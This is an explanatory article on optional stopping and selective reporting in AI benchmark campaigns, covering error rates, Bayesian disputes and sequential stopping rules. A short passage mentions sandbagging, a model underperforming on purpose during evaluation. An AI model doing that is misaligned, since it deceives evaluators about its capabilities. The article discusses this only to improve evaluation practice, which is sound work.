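# Preventing optional stopping and selective reporting in AI evaluation campaigns

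## What is decided while an evaluation is running

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In the most common kind, the evaluator gives the system a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reports the share it completes. Many tested systems are now agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often have it try each task several times. An evaluation campaign is a planned set of these attempts, meant to produce results that will be reported. It can last hours or weeks.

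The people running an evaluation can usually see scores as they arrive, and they keep making choices while they watch. Optional stopping means ending or extending data collection because of the results so far, without a rule and an analysis that allow for it. Selective reporting means choosing which runs, systems, settings, measures or analyses to publish after seeing their results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) traces much of psychology's replication crisis to such choices, often made without intent to mislead. It cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

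### From plan to published number

In a small example campaign, an evaluator wants to know whether agent A is better than agent B at repairing software faults. She picks 200 tasks and has each agent attempt every task five times. Each attempt is called a run, so there are 1,000 runs per agent and 2,000 in all. She plans to publish the difference in success rate, A's percentage minus B's.

Guides to evaluation divide the work into similar stages. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) divides the process into design, implementation, execution and documentation. *Automated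 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the middle of the process in the most detail. It comes from NAAIMES, an international network in which nine countries and the European Union work on methods for measuring advanced AI. The guide's steps are, in order, the protocol, trials of prompts and settings, the code, small test runs, the full run and debugging.

For A and B, the plan names the tasks, the settings, the number of runs and the analysis. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol aimed partly at small teams, has evaluators preregister (record a dated plan) before the later stages begin. A small trial, or pilot, then follows on tasks outside the 200 to find faults. After the pilot, the evaluation runs on a harness, the software that gives each task to the agent, supplies its tools and records what it does. One public harness, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl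 and colleagues, 2025), can run agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and it logs every model call and tracks cost.

Each run produces a transcript, the full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, turns the output into a score. Here the grader is a program that runs the repaired software's tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The analyst averages the 1,000 scores for each agent, subtracts one average from the other, and writes the report.

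### Reading a lead of five points

Suppose agent A finishes with a success rate of 52% and agent B with 47%. Luck could account for some or all of that gap. Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same underlying success rate on tasks of this kind. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 often counts as evidence of a real difference. Under this convention, an evaluator comparing equally good agents will wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty, which is the false-positive rate. That rate applies only if the evaluator analyzes the data once, after collecting an amount fixed beforehand. Checking the results repeatedly, with a chance to stop at each check, raises the rate.

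The standard error describes how much the estimated gap would typically vary if she repeated the whole campaign with fresh tasks of the same kind. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors from the estimated gap gives a 95% confidence interval. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true difference.

If the 2,000 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The interval would run from 0.6 to 9.4 points, with a p-value near 0.025, and A would have won. But runs on the same task are not independent. If A has solved a task four times, it will probably solve it a fifth time. In the extreme case, where each agent either always or never solves a given task, five runs of that task give no more information than one.

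A simple remedy is to subtract B's success rate from A's on each task, which gives 200 numbers. If their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from their average) is 40 points, the standard error is 40 divided by the square root of 200, or 2.8 points. The interval now runs from −0.5 to 10.5 and the p-value is about 0.08, so A's win is no longer established, even though the scores are the same.

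In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST proposes a more elaborate method using generalised linear mixed models, a family of regression models suited to data that fall into groups. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques in many cases. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), evaluators mostly publish a single aggregate score, without systematically accounting for uncertainty or for the grouping of runs within tasks. Readers of such a score cannot tell whether a lead is solid or could have resulted from a few decisions made late in the evaluation.

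### The choices still open

**Stopping.** A team may end a campaign after 1,200 of 2,000 planned runs, with A six points ahead, because its budget is shrinking. Budget shortages and provider outages are sometimes the real reason for stopping, but the same team might well have found the money for the other 800 runs if A had been one point behind. *Control Channel*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a command that prevents new runs from starting and lets those under way finish. The manual recommends it for when "you've seen enough", which could mean that the budget is nearly spent or that the team likes the score. Stopping early also changes the mix of tasks, because quick runs finish first and the missing ones may be disproportionately long and hard.

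**Extending.** Suppose all 2,000 runs are finished, the p-value is 0.08, and someone proposes two more runs per task "to be sure". Few would have proposed this if the p-value had been 0.03. Collecting extra data is not wrong in itself, but a team that does so only after disappointing results increases its chance of getting the result it hoped for by luck. Raising limits can have a similar effect. Inspect lets an operator change limits on individual runs while they are in progress, so someone who sees A run out of its allowance just short of a solution can raise its limit, and may never check whether B was in the same position.

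**Rerunning.** Repeating a run is clearly reasonable when a server failure ended it. Inspect will requeue runs that ended in an error or that an operator cancelled, but not those that completed normally. This prevents the crudest abuse, repeating wrong answers until they come out right. However, an operator can still read a transcript in progress, cancel a run that is going badly and requeue it.

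**Excluding.** Evaluators differ on whether a crashed run counts as a failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scored sandbox crashes and timeouts as failures. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) marked runs with such faults invalid and repeated them, under a policy that was declared beforehand and identical for both harnesses under comparison. Suppose 30 of A's 1,000 runs crashed and 504 of the other 970 succeeded. A scores 50.4% if crashes count as failures and 52.0% if they are excluded. Both conventions are defensible, but a team that already knows the two totals is choosing between scores, which here differ by about a third of A's lead.

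Some exclusions have to be made after the runs. Kapoor and colleagues dropped a scaffold (the program around a model that makes it an agent) after an automated reading of the logs uncovered a data leak that invalidated its results. They had already paid for the runs, and they disclosed the exclusion.

**Repairing code or prompts.** The case for intervening is strongest when code or prompts are faulty, because the resulting errors can be larger than the differences under study. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined an airline customer-service benchmark on the leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues. A general-purpose agent trailed a scaffold written for the benchmark by 13 points, over nine models and 41 tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often signed off in a way that did not trigger the ending.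 As a result, the grader scored 51% of the general-purpose agent's runs and 98% of the scaffold's, and the harness stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two tied. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning.

The fault had produced no crash or error message, and the original result was believable because one might expect a generalist to lose to a specialist. A team would have had a motive to look for a fault if it had hoped the generalist would win, but not if it was content with the ranking. So even when every repair is correct, knowing the scores can determine which faults a team finds.

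Ordinary debugging advice also directs attention to failures. NAAIMES tells evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or anomalous runs, and UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows how to filter for incorrect answers to check whether the scorer was at fault. This is sensible, since many grader errors are found there, but reviewing only failures can bias a comparison. Suppose A truly solved 500 of its 1,000 runs, and the grader failed 20 good solutions and passed 20 bad ones. The errors cancel out, so A's score of 50% happens to be correct. A reviewer who reads only the failures restores credit for the 20 good solutions but misses the 20 bad ones, which raises A's score to 52%. If B gets no such review, A gains two percentage points on B even though each correction was justified.

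Prompts raise the same problem. If an evaluator clarifies an instruction after seeing model A misinterpret it, and then reruns only the tasks A failed, A gets a second attempt with a clearer prompt.

**Publishing.** When the runs are over, someone still has to choose which result to headline. It could cover all 200 tasks or only those free of technical trouble, and it could be the average over five runs or the share of tasks solved at least once. The more versions exist, the more room there is for selective reporting. Vaccaro measured anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary first number on a later estimate, in language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

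### What large campaigns add

Vaccaro attributes such searching to its low cost. Running another configuration in a behavioural experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting human subjects is slow and expensive. Big agent campaigns are expensive too, which creates different temptations. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the price of one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and of one pass over a version with visual material at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of their 21,730 runs at about $40,000, though the true figure may be lower because Liu found that the Kapoor team's harness had counted many model calls twice. At such prices, few teams will run a campaign fifty times and pick the best. They are more likely to stop a little early, pay for a small extension, or look for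 a way to save a run they have already paid for.

Large evaluations give teams more reason to check on progress during the run, because a fault found on the first morning wastes far less time and computation than one found at the end. *Knowing When to Stop* calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions need one million calls for a single model. Kapoor and colleagues note that one benchmark can take weeks if its tasks run one after another.

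Tools that show an evaluation's progress often show its results too. Inspect can compute interim metrics by briefly pausing each unfinished attempt, scoring the work so far and letting it continue. The operator can issue commands to stop, cancel or requeue from the same terminal. UK AISI also supplies instructions for coding agents that launch and supervise evaluations, so a coding agent may be the one reacting to interim scores.

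### Related problems with other causes

Several other faults can make a score misleading even if nobody changes the campaign after it starts. For example, if a developer trained A on the test tasks, A will do better on them than on new tasks of the same kind. A stopping rule can't remove this distortion because it exists before the first run.

Tuning prompts on the reported tasks comes closer to optional stopping, since someone does act on scores. But the tuner uses them to fit the prompts to these particular tasks, so the final score overstates performance on other tasks even if every planned run takes place and every result is reported. NAAIMES counts this tuning among the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. It suggests keeping the data separate, with a handful of items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for an evaluation set that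 nobody looks at until tuning is over.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding the scores from staff until the campaign ends would keep staff from steering the campaign, but the scores would still be too low because the model itself lowers them during the runs.

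## Optional stopping and the errors it causes

An evaluator who compares two equally good agents with a single test at the planned end, and declares a winner if the p-value is below 0.05, has a 5% chance of a false positive. If she also tests halfway through, and would stop there on a p-value below 0.05, she has two chances of a false positive, and the overall rate rises to about 8%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such rates in 1969 for equally spaced tests on normally distributed data. Sanborn and Hills reproduce their table in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*. The rate is 14% for five tests, 19% for ten, 25% for twenty and 32% for fifty.

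The false-positive rate grows more slowly than the number of tests because each test reuses all the earlier data. Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, compared with 14% for five tests on accumulating data. The rate still approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely. The threshold stays at 1.96 standard errors, while the gap, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data arrive and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, by the law of the iterated logarithm. This happens very slowly, and a campaign of 200 tasks ends long before the rate gets near 100%. The realistic danger is a false-positive rate of perhaps 15 or 30% when the reported rate is 5%.

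Medical statisticians have warned about repeated significance testing for decades. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note by McPherson with making it plain to doctors that ten unadjusted tests raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Even so, in a 2012 survey that Sanborn and Hills cite, 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% admitted to stopping early because they had found what they were looking for.

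### Five looks at agents A and B

Suppose the harness runs the 200 tasks of the example campaign in random order, and the evaluator tests the gap between A and B after every 40. The first four tests are interim looks, and the fifth comes after data collection ends. The difference per task has a standard deviation of 40 points, so the standard error after *n* tasks is 40/√*n*, and a lead counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

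| Tasks completed | Lead needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of a false positive by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 points | 5% |
| 80 | 8.8 points | 8% |
| 120 | 7.2 points | 11% |
| 160 | 6.2 points | 13% |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 14% |

A finished five points ahead with a p-value of 0.08. It could have led by 7.5 points on the first 120 tasks and by only 1.25 points on the remaining 80. In that case, an evaluator who stopped at 120 tasks would have published a lead of 7.5 points with a p-value of 0.04. Her write-up would be accurate except for the implied claim that results like hers arise by luck one time in twenty.

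The confidence interval suffers in the same way. If the agents are equally good, the 95% interval at the moment of stopping excludes zero in 14% of campaigns, so it contains the truth only 86% of the time. And five looks is a modest number. A dashboard that refreshes after every task offers 200, among them the fifty equally spaced ones in the 1969 table, so someone prepared to stop at any of them has a false-positive rate above 32%. (The figures are approximate for real scores, especially in the first few tasks, where the normal distribution fits badly.)

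### Why the published lead is too large

Optional stopping inflates the false-positive rate, which matters only if the agents are equal, but it also distorts the estimated lead when A really is better. Suppose a campaign has two halves and A's true lead is five points. In each half, luck moves the observed lead up or down by four points with equal probability, so each half shows a lead of either nine points or one. If the evaluator always completes both halves, she reports nine, five, five or one with equal probability, and these average to the true lead of five.

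If she can stop after the first half when it shows nine points, half of all campaigns end there and report nine. The other half show one point and continue. Their final averages are equally likely to be five or one, so they report three on average. The average report over all campaigns is therefore six. Stopping early raises the average because only the unlucky first halves are averaged with new data.

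In the campaign with five looks, the exaggeration can be much larger. Suppose A's true lead is three points. A lead must be at least 5.5 points to be significant at any look, so every significant win overstates the true lead. This would also happen with a single test at the end, because 200 tasks are too few to reliably detect a three-point lead. Early stopping makes the exaggeration worse, since a lead after 40 tasks must be at least 12.4 points to be significant, over four times the true lead. Corrected thresholds can bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, but they do not by themselves remove this bias from the estimate.

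### Cases at the edge of the definition

A campaign used optional stopping if it would have ended at a different run if the scores had been different.

Ending a campaign because its budget ran out is not optional stopping, unless the team would have found more money had the scores been worse. The case is less clear when nobody looks at the scores but failed runs cost more than successful ones, because a budget cap then ends the campaign sooner for a weak agent.

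Looking at scores is harmless if the person looking cannot change the campaign, because the error rate depends on what people would do in response to what they see. Operators who have a stop command in the same terminal usually can change the campaign.

Adding tasks after a result that narrowly misses significance is optional stopping, though its effect can be small. Suppose an evaluator would add 200 new tasks only if the first 200 gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, and would then test all 400 together. This raises her false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.8%. If she would add them after any non-significant result, the rate is about 8%. She might also have extended again if the second test gave 0.07. Without a written rule, nobody, probably including the evaluator, knows which of these procedures she was following, so nobody can calculate the correct p-value.

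### Stopping when nothing has happened

The definition also covers campaigns that end because the result is reassuring. For example, a team might plan 300 runs to test whether a model can complete a dangerous step in a cyberattack, then stop after 50 failures in a row because it thinks it has enough evidence.

If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The bound is 5.8% for 0 successes in 50 runs and 1.0% for 0 in 300; dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers. A model with a true rate of 2% would have no successes in 50 runs 36% of the time, but in 300 runs only 0.2% of the time. A 2% rate can be dangerous, since an attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Knowing When to Stop*, which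 introduces UK AISI's stopping software optstop, Pilditch writes that the danger of stopping too early to see rare successes is most acute in capability detection. Optstop delays stopping when scores are close to zero.

The bound of 5.8% is still valid if the team decides to stop at zero, because fifty straight failures have the probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ whatever the team would have done after a success. The error is to report the rate as 0% or to write that the model cannot do the task. Suppose the team stops after 50 runs if it has seen no success and otherwise completes all 300. With a true rate of 2%, the reported success rate will average 1.4% over many such campaigns, and in more than a third of them it will be zero. If the 50 runs were five attempts at each of ten tasks, they carry less information than 50 independent runs, so the bound should be higher than 5.8%.

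A team looking for failures can err in the other direction. Suppose a critic attacks a model's safeguards until one attack works, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts. If each attack has a 2% chance of succeeding, the reported rate will average about 8%. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which result ends the campaign. A developer can overstate a model's capabilities by stopping a benchmark after a high score, or understate them by stopping a dangerous-capability test after a run of failures.

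Optional stopping can be just as misleading when a team hopes to find no significant difference. Suppose a new model is truly eight points better than its predecessor on a set of hazardous tasks, with the same spread of 40 points per task as before. A test would detect the increase 81% of the time after 200 tasks, but only 24% of the time after 40. A team that prefers not to find an increase can therefore usually avoid finding one by stopping early. The conventional 5% threshold doesn't prevent this, because it limits false positives and the error here is a missed increase.

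### The argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant

These calculations imply that two teams with identical data may have to report different p-values. For example, two teams might run the same 200 tasks and get identical scores, with a p-value of 0.04. One team looked at its results only at the end. The other looked after every 40 tasks and would have stopped at a significant lead, but did not see one until the last test. Only the first team may report 0.04. Many statisticians, most of them Bayesians, think it absurd that evidence should depend on what a team would have done with data it never saw.

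Suppose an agent succeeds in nine runs and fails in three, with the last run a failure, and an evaluator tests whether its success rate is above 50%. If she had planned twelve runs, the p-value is the chance of nine or more heads in twelve tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4096, or 0.073. If she had planned to stop at the third failure, the p-value is the chance of needing at least twelve runs to reach it. This is the chance of at most two failures in the first eleven runs, which is 67/2048, or 0.033. The same twelve results are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

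If θ is the unknown success rate, the probability of the observed counts is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. Each expression, treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is a likelihood function. The two functions differ only by a constant factor of four, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ is the same under both plans.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts two modest principles must treat the two results as equal evidence. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2013) sets out his argument to contest it. The argument applies to the twelve runs as follows.

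1. **Sufficiency.** Within one experiment, two outcomes carry the same evidence about θ if they agree on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about θ. In twelve planned runs, the number of successes is such a summary, and their order adds nothing.
2. **Conditionality.** If a coin toss unrelated to θ decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is that of the experiment actually run. A person who happened to draw the precise instrument need not average her margin of error with that of the crude one she did not use.
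3. Imagine that a coin toss had chosen between the two plans. In this combined experiment the counts nine and three can arise under either plan, with proportional likelihoods. A sufficient statistic can therefore omit which plan produced them, and by sufficiency the two outcomes carry the same evidence.
4. By conditionality, each outcome carries the same evidence in the combined experiment as it would if its own plan had been the only one.
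5. Therefore nine successes and three failures carry the same evidence under both plans.

The general conclusion is the strong likelihood principle: results from different experiments are equal evidence about the quantity they share if their likelihood functions are proportional. This principle also applies to stopping rules. If a rule depends only on the data collected so far, then given those data, the decision to stop does not depend on θ. The rule can therefore change the likelihood by at most a constant factor, so by the likelihood principle it is irrelevant to the evidence, a result called the stopping rule principle. It does not cover someone who stops because of something else she knows about the agents, such as an unreported earlier campaign.

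People disagree sharply about the principle. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the Bayesian statistician L. J. Savage, who thought it "patently wrong" when he first heard it in 1952, and later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right".

### The error-statistical reply

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that the strength of evidence depends on the error rates of the procedure that produced it. In her view, a result supports a claim only if the procedure would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In her example, an experimenter keeps sampling until the average lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, which first happens at observation 169. A colleague who had planned 169 observations could obtain the same average. Under the likelihood principle, the two results are equally strong evidence against a true value of zero. But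 if the true value were zero, the colleague would have had a 5% chance of a result at least this far from zero, whereas the experimenter was certain to get one eventually. Birnbaum, who had argued for the likelihood principle, later rejected it because it did not control the probability of misleading interpretations.

She also disputes the logic. Step 3 establishes that the outcomes are equivalent for inferences that average over both plans, since it treats the combined experiment as the one performed. Step 4 invokes conditionality, under which the analyst should not average over a plan that nobody carried out. According to Mayo, the equivalence from step 3 no longer applies once the analyst stops averaging, so a person can accept both principles and still treat the stopping rule as relevant. Dawid (2014), in his *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*,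 replies that she has confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one due to David Cox, and that the proof therefore stands. He adds that the stopping rule might be irrelevant even under weaker premises.

Neither side of this dispute allows an evaluator who publishes p-values to check the data five times, stop when the p-value reaches 0.04 and report 0.04. Mayo quotes Berger and Wolpert, who defend the likelihood principle, as calling it potentially "a serious error" to stop when the data look good and then use frequentist measures of evidence. Their remedy is to give up p-values.

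In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML*, Mayo observes that people who audit AI systems already judge a result by the procedure that produced it, as she does. They object when a developer searches through fairness measures until one looks good, because such a search would easily produce a favourable result even for an unfair system. The same objection applies to stopping an evaluation when the results look favourable.

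### When Bayesian results survive optional stopping

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true effects, and updates it with the data. When comparing two hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, argued that posterior odds can be interpreted the same way however the researcher decides when to stop collecting data.

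Rouder tested this by simulation. The true effect was equally likely to be zero or 0.4 standard deviations, and each simulated researcher collected data until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1. Rouder then grouped the experiments by their final odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. If the odds are calibrated, meaning that they match these counts, a group with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null should contain 3.5 experiments with no effect for every one with an effect. In an earlier run with a fixed sample of ten, the counts were 3,072 and 858, or 3.6 to 1. The match was as good with optional stopping.

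De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept Rouder's simulation but question what it represents. For hypotheses that allow a range of effects, Rouder drew each true effect from the same prior that the analysis used. That suits a researcher who believes her prior, but most applied work uses default priors, which people choose for convenience or mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald took a popular default test, fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations, and again stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or at 25 observations. With a fixed sample size, the stated odds were slightly off. With optional stopping, the stated odds in experiments that stopped early were considerably higher than the counts justified.

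The default prior in that test is a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Applied to agents A and B, with one standard deviation equal to 40 points, it would assign a 50% probability to a true gap of more than 40 points and about 24% to an impossible gap of more than 100 points. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians whether they would accept a bet implied by another default prior, and most declined. That prior, which is for success rates, assigns far more probability to values near 0 or 1 than to values near one half.

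The choice of prior can greatly change the result. Suppose the evaluator stops after 40 tasks with A leading by 13 points, and true gaps between agents of this kind are spread around zero with a standard deviation of five points. If her prior matches this spread, her best estimate of A's lead is 5.0 points, with a 90% probability that A is better. The estimate is well below the observed lead because 40 tasks provide little evidence. With a prior standard deviation of 40 points, her estimate is 12.7 points and the probability is 98%, so the result keeps nearly all of the exaggeration in the early lead.

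Rouder is right if the prior describes the effects that actually occur and does not change with the stopping rule. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald show that calibration holds for any stopping time if the prior does not change with the stopping rule, but they too regard this result as having limited practical value if nobody quite believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald are right about default priors and a fixed true effect. That situation is more common in evaluation, because A and B have one true gap and few teams have a good enough record of past gaps to build a prior from.

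Some default priors depend on the design of the experiment. In one regression example, a researcher plans 40 plant pots with various doses of fertiliser and checks the results after 23. The prior depends on the doses included, so it is unclear whether she should use the prior for 23 pots or for 40. An evaluator who adjusts for task difficulty in a regression could face the same choice each time they check the results. However, for certain background quantities, such as an unknown variance, a particular default prior preserves calibration whatever the true value is.

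Bayes factors can also satisfy a frequentist standard. If the true hypothesis is a single fixed value, the probability that the Bayes factor in favour of a false rival ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, however often the researcher looks. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps false positives to 5% or fewer, and e-values extend the same idea. But Sanborn and Hills stress that the bound requires one of the two hypotheses to be true. Their example of two biased coins also applies to comparing agents. Suppose an evaluator looks only at tasks that exactly one agent solves, and tests the hypothesis that agent A wins 75% of them against the hypothesis that A wins 25%. Each win for A multiplies the Bayes factor for the first hypothesis by three and each loss divides it by three, so a net lead of three wins gives a Bayes factor of 27. If the agents are in fact equal, both hypotheses are false, and an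 evaluator who waits for A to take that lead has a 56% chance of seeing it within 25 such tasks.

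## Stopping rules that allow interim looks

The simplest protection against optional stopping is to fix the number of tasks and runs in advance and test once, after all of them are complete. The evaluator calculates the number from the smallest difference she cares about. The planned 200 tasks will detect a true lead of eight points about four times in five, but detecting a lead of five points equally often would take about 500. The drawback is that she must pay for all 200 tasks even if A leads by 30 points after the first 40.

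### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 Abraham Wald described a test in which the results determine when to stop. Suppose A and B attempt each task once, and the evaluator counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. Her null hypothesis is that A wins half of these, and her alternative is that A wins 70%. After each such task she updates the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null, which here equals the Bayes factor. A win for A multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and a loss multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

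If she accepts a false-positive rate α of 5% and a false-negative rate β of 20%, Wald's limits are (1 − β)/α = 16 and β/(1 − α) = 0.21. She declares A better if the ratio reaches 16, gives up if it falls to 0.21, and otherwise continues. By Wald's approximations, the test averages 15 counted tasks if the agents are equal and 23 if A's true win rate is 70%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 37.

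The test has no maximum length, however. With independent tasks it always ends eventually, but a single campaign can run far longer than average, and a benchmark may run out of tasks before the test reaches a decision. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted the test because it is "bound to continue infinitely" when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses, though that description is too strong.

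### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

Group-sequential rules allow a few looks at planned points, with a stricter threshold than p < 0.05 to offset the extra chances of a false positive. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a very strict threshold and relaxing it as data accumulate. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares these rules for five equally spaced looks. Pocock's threshold is about p < 0.016 at each look, while O'Brien and Fleming's ends at about p < 0.04. A third rule, Peto's, uses p < 0.001 at the first four looks and p < 0.05 at the last.

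*Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) gives the O'Brien–Fleming rule as a formula. At look *r* of *R*, a lead is significant if it exceeds *C*√(*R*/*r*) standard errors. For five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, *C* is about 2.04. The table applies the rules to agents A and B.

| Tasks completed | Lead needed, no correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Peto |
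|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 points | 15.3 | 28.8 | 20.8 |
| 80 | 8.8 points | 10.8 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| 120 | 7.2 points | 8.8 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| 160 | 6.2 points | 7.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

In the campaign where A led by 7.5 points after 120 tasks and finished five ahead, none of the corrected rules would have stopped at 120 or declared a winner at the end. If A had finished six points ahead, the lead would have been significant under O'Brien–Fleming and Peto but not under Pocock, which uses more of the permitted error on early looks.

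The O'Brien–Fleming column is easier to remember as a total. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines the rule as a fixed limit on the accumulated effect. To reach that limit, A must have solved the equivalent of about 11.5 more tasks than B, whether they have attempted 40 or 200.

Interim looks also reduce statistical power somewhat. To keep the same chance of detecting a real lead, an evaluator who would have used 200 tasks for a single test needs a maximum of about 206 under O'Brien–Fleming and about 246 under Pocock. If the lead is large, she will often stop well before the maximum. Pocock later recommended against his own rule. O'Brien–Fleming is the better default for most comparisons of agents, because it makes the final test only slightly stricter and stops early only for a gap that hardly anyone would dispute.

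Both rules assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. Alpha-spending functions relax this assumption. The plan states how much of the 5% the evaluator may spend by the time a given fraction of the data is in, and she calculates each threshold from the actual timing of the look. A look planned for 50% of the tasks can then happen at 53%, as long as the scores did not influence the delay.

Investigators used such a function in a Brazilian stroke trial that Ciolino and colleagues describe. They planned for 690 patients, but the result crossed the threshold when 174 had completed follow-up. By the time enrolment stopped, 221 patients had joined, and the final analysis included all of them. Agent campaigns can overrun in the same way, because many runs may be in progress when a lead crosses the threshold. The plan should state in advance whether those runs will finish and count.

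Some interim looks are used only to stop a comparison that is unlikely to reach significance. In a futility analysis, the evaluator calculates the conditional power, which is the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. Suppose A leads by one point after 120 tasks. To reach the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at 200 tasks, A must lead by about 12.9 points on the remaining 80. The chance is about 14% if A's true lead is eight points and 0.4% if it is one point. According to Ciolino and colleagues, trials typically use a conditional power cutoff between 10% and 20%. Stopping for futility does not raise the false-positive rate, but it makes missed differences more likely. Futility is therefore a poor reason to stop a test of dangerous capabilities, where missing a difference is the more serious error.

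The report should let readers reconstruct the evaluator's stopping rule. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a guideline for reporting randomised trials, includes an item on explaining interim analyses and stopping guidelines. One of its examples gives a threshold of 0.00312 for a single look halfway and 0.04761 for the final test. If a campaign with five planned Pocock looks stops at the third with p = 0.01, the evaluator may claim significance at the 5% level but should not report 0.01 as the overall p-value.

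### Betting against the null hypothesis

Anytime-valid methods let evaluators check the results after every task and stop for any reason. Many of these methods are based on betting. For example, a bettor might start with one dollar and, before each task, stake 40% of her capital on A beating B. The odds are even, which is fair if the agents are equally good. If only A solves the task, her capital is multiplied by 1.4. If only B solves it, her capital is multiplied by 0.6. If both or neither solve it, she gets her stake back. Wald's test has the same factors because its likelihood ratio equals the bettor's capital.

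If the null hypothesis is true, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average factor is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1 and her expected capital stays at one dollar. An e-value is any non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one, so her capital at any moment is an e-value. A large e-value is evidence against the null because large values are rare when the null is true.

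Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that her capital *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. The limit on how often a Bayes factor can mislead is a special case. To see why the inequality holds, suppose she quits as soon as she has 20 dollars. Choosing when to leave a fair game cannot raise its expected value, so she still expects to hold at most one dollar. If she has probability *q* of ever reaching 20 dollars, those cases contribute 20*q* to the expectation, so *q* cannot exceed 1/20. The evaluator can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the capital reaches 20 dollars.

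If A wins two tasks, loses one and wins another, the capital goes from 1 to 1.40, 1.96, 1.18 and 1.65. After twelve wins and two losses it is 1.4¹² × 0.6², or 20.4, and the evaluator can declare A better. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 14 such tasks would be significant with only eleven wins and three losses (p = 0.029). The capital would then be 8.7, too little to declare A better. The capital rule requires stronger evidence because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time.

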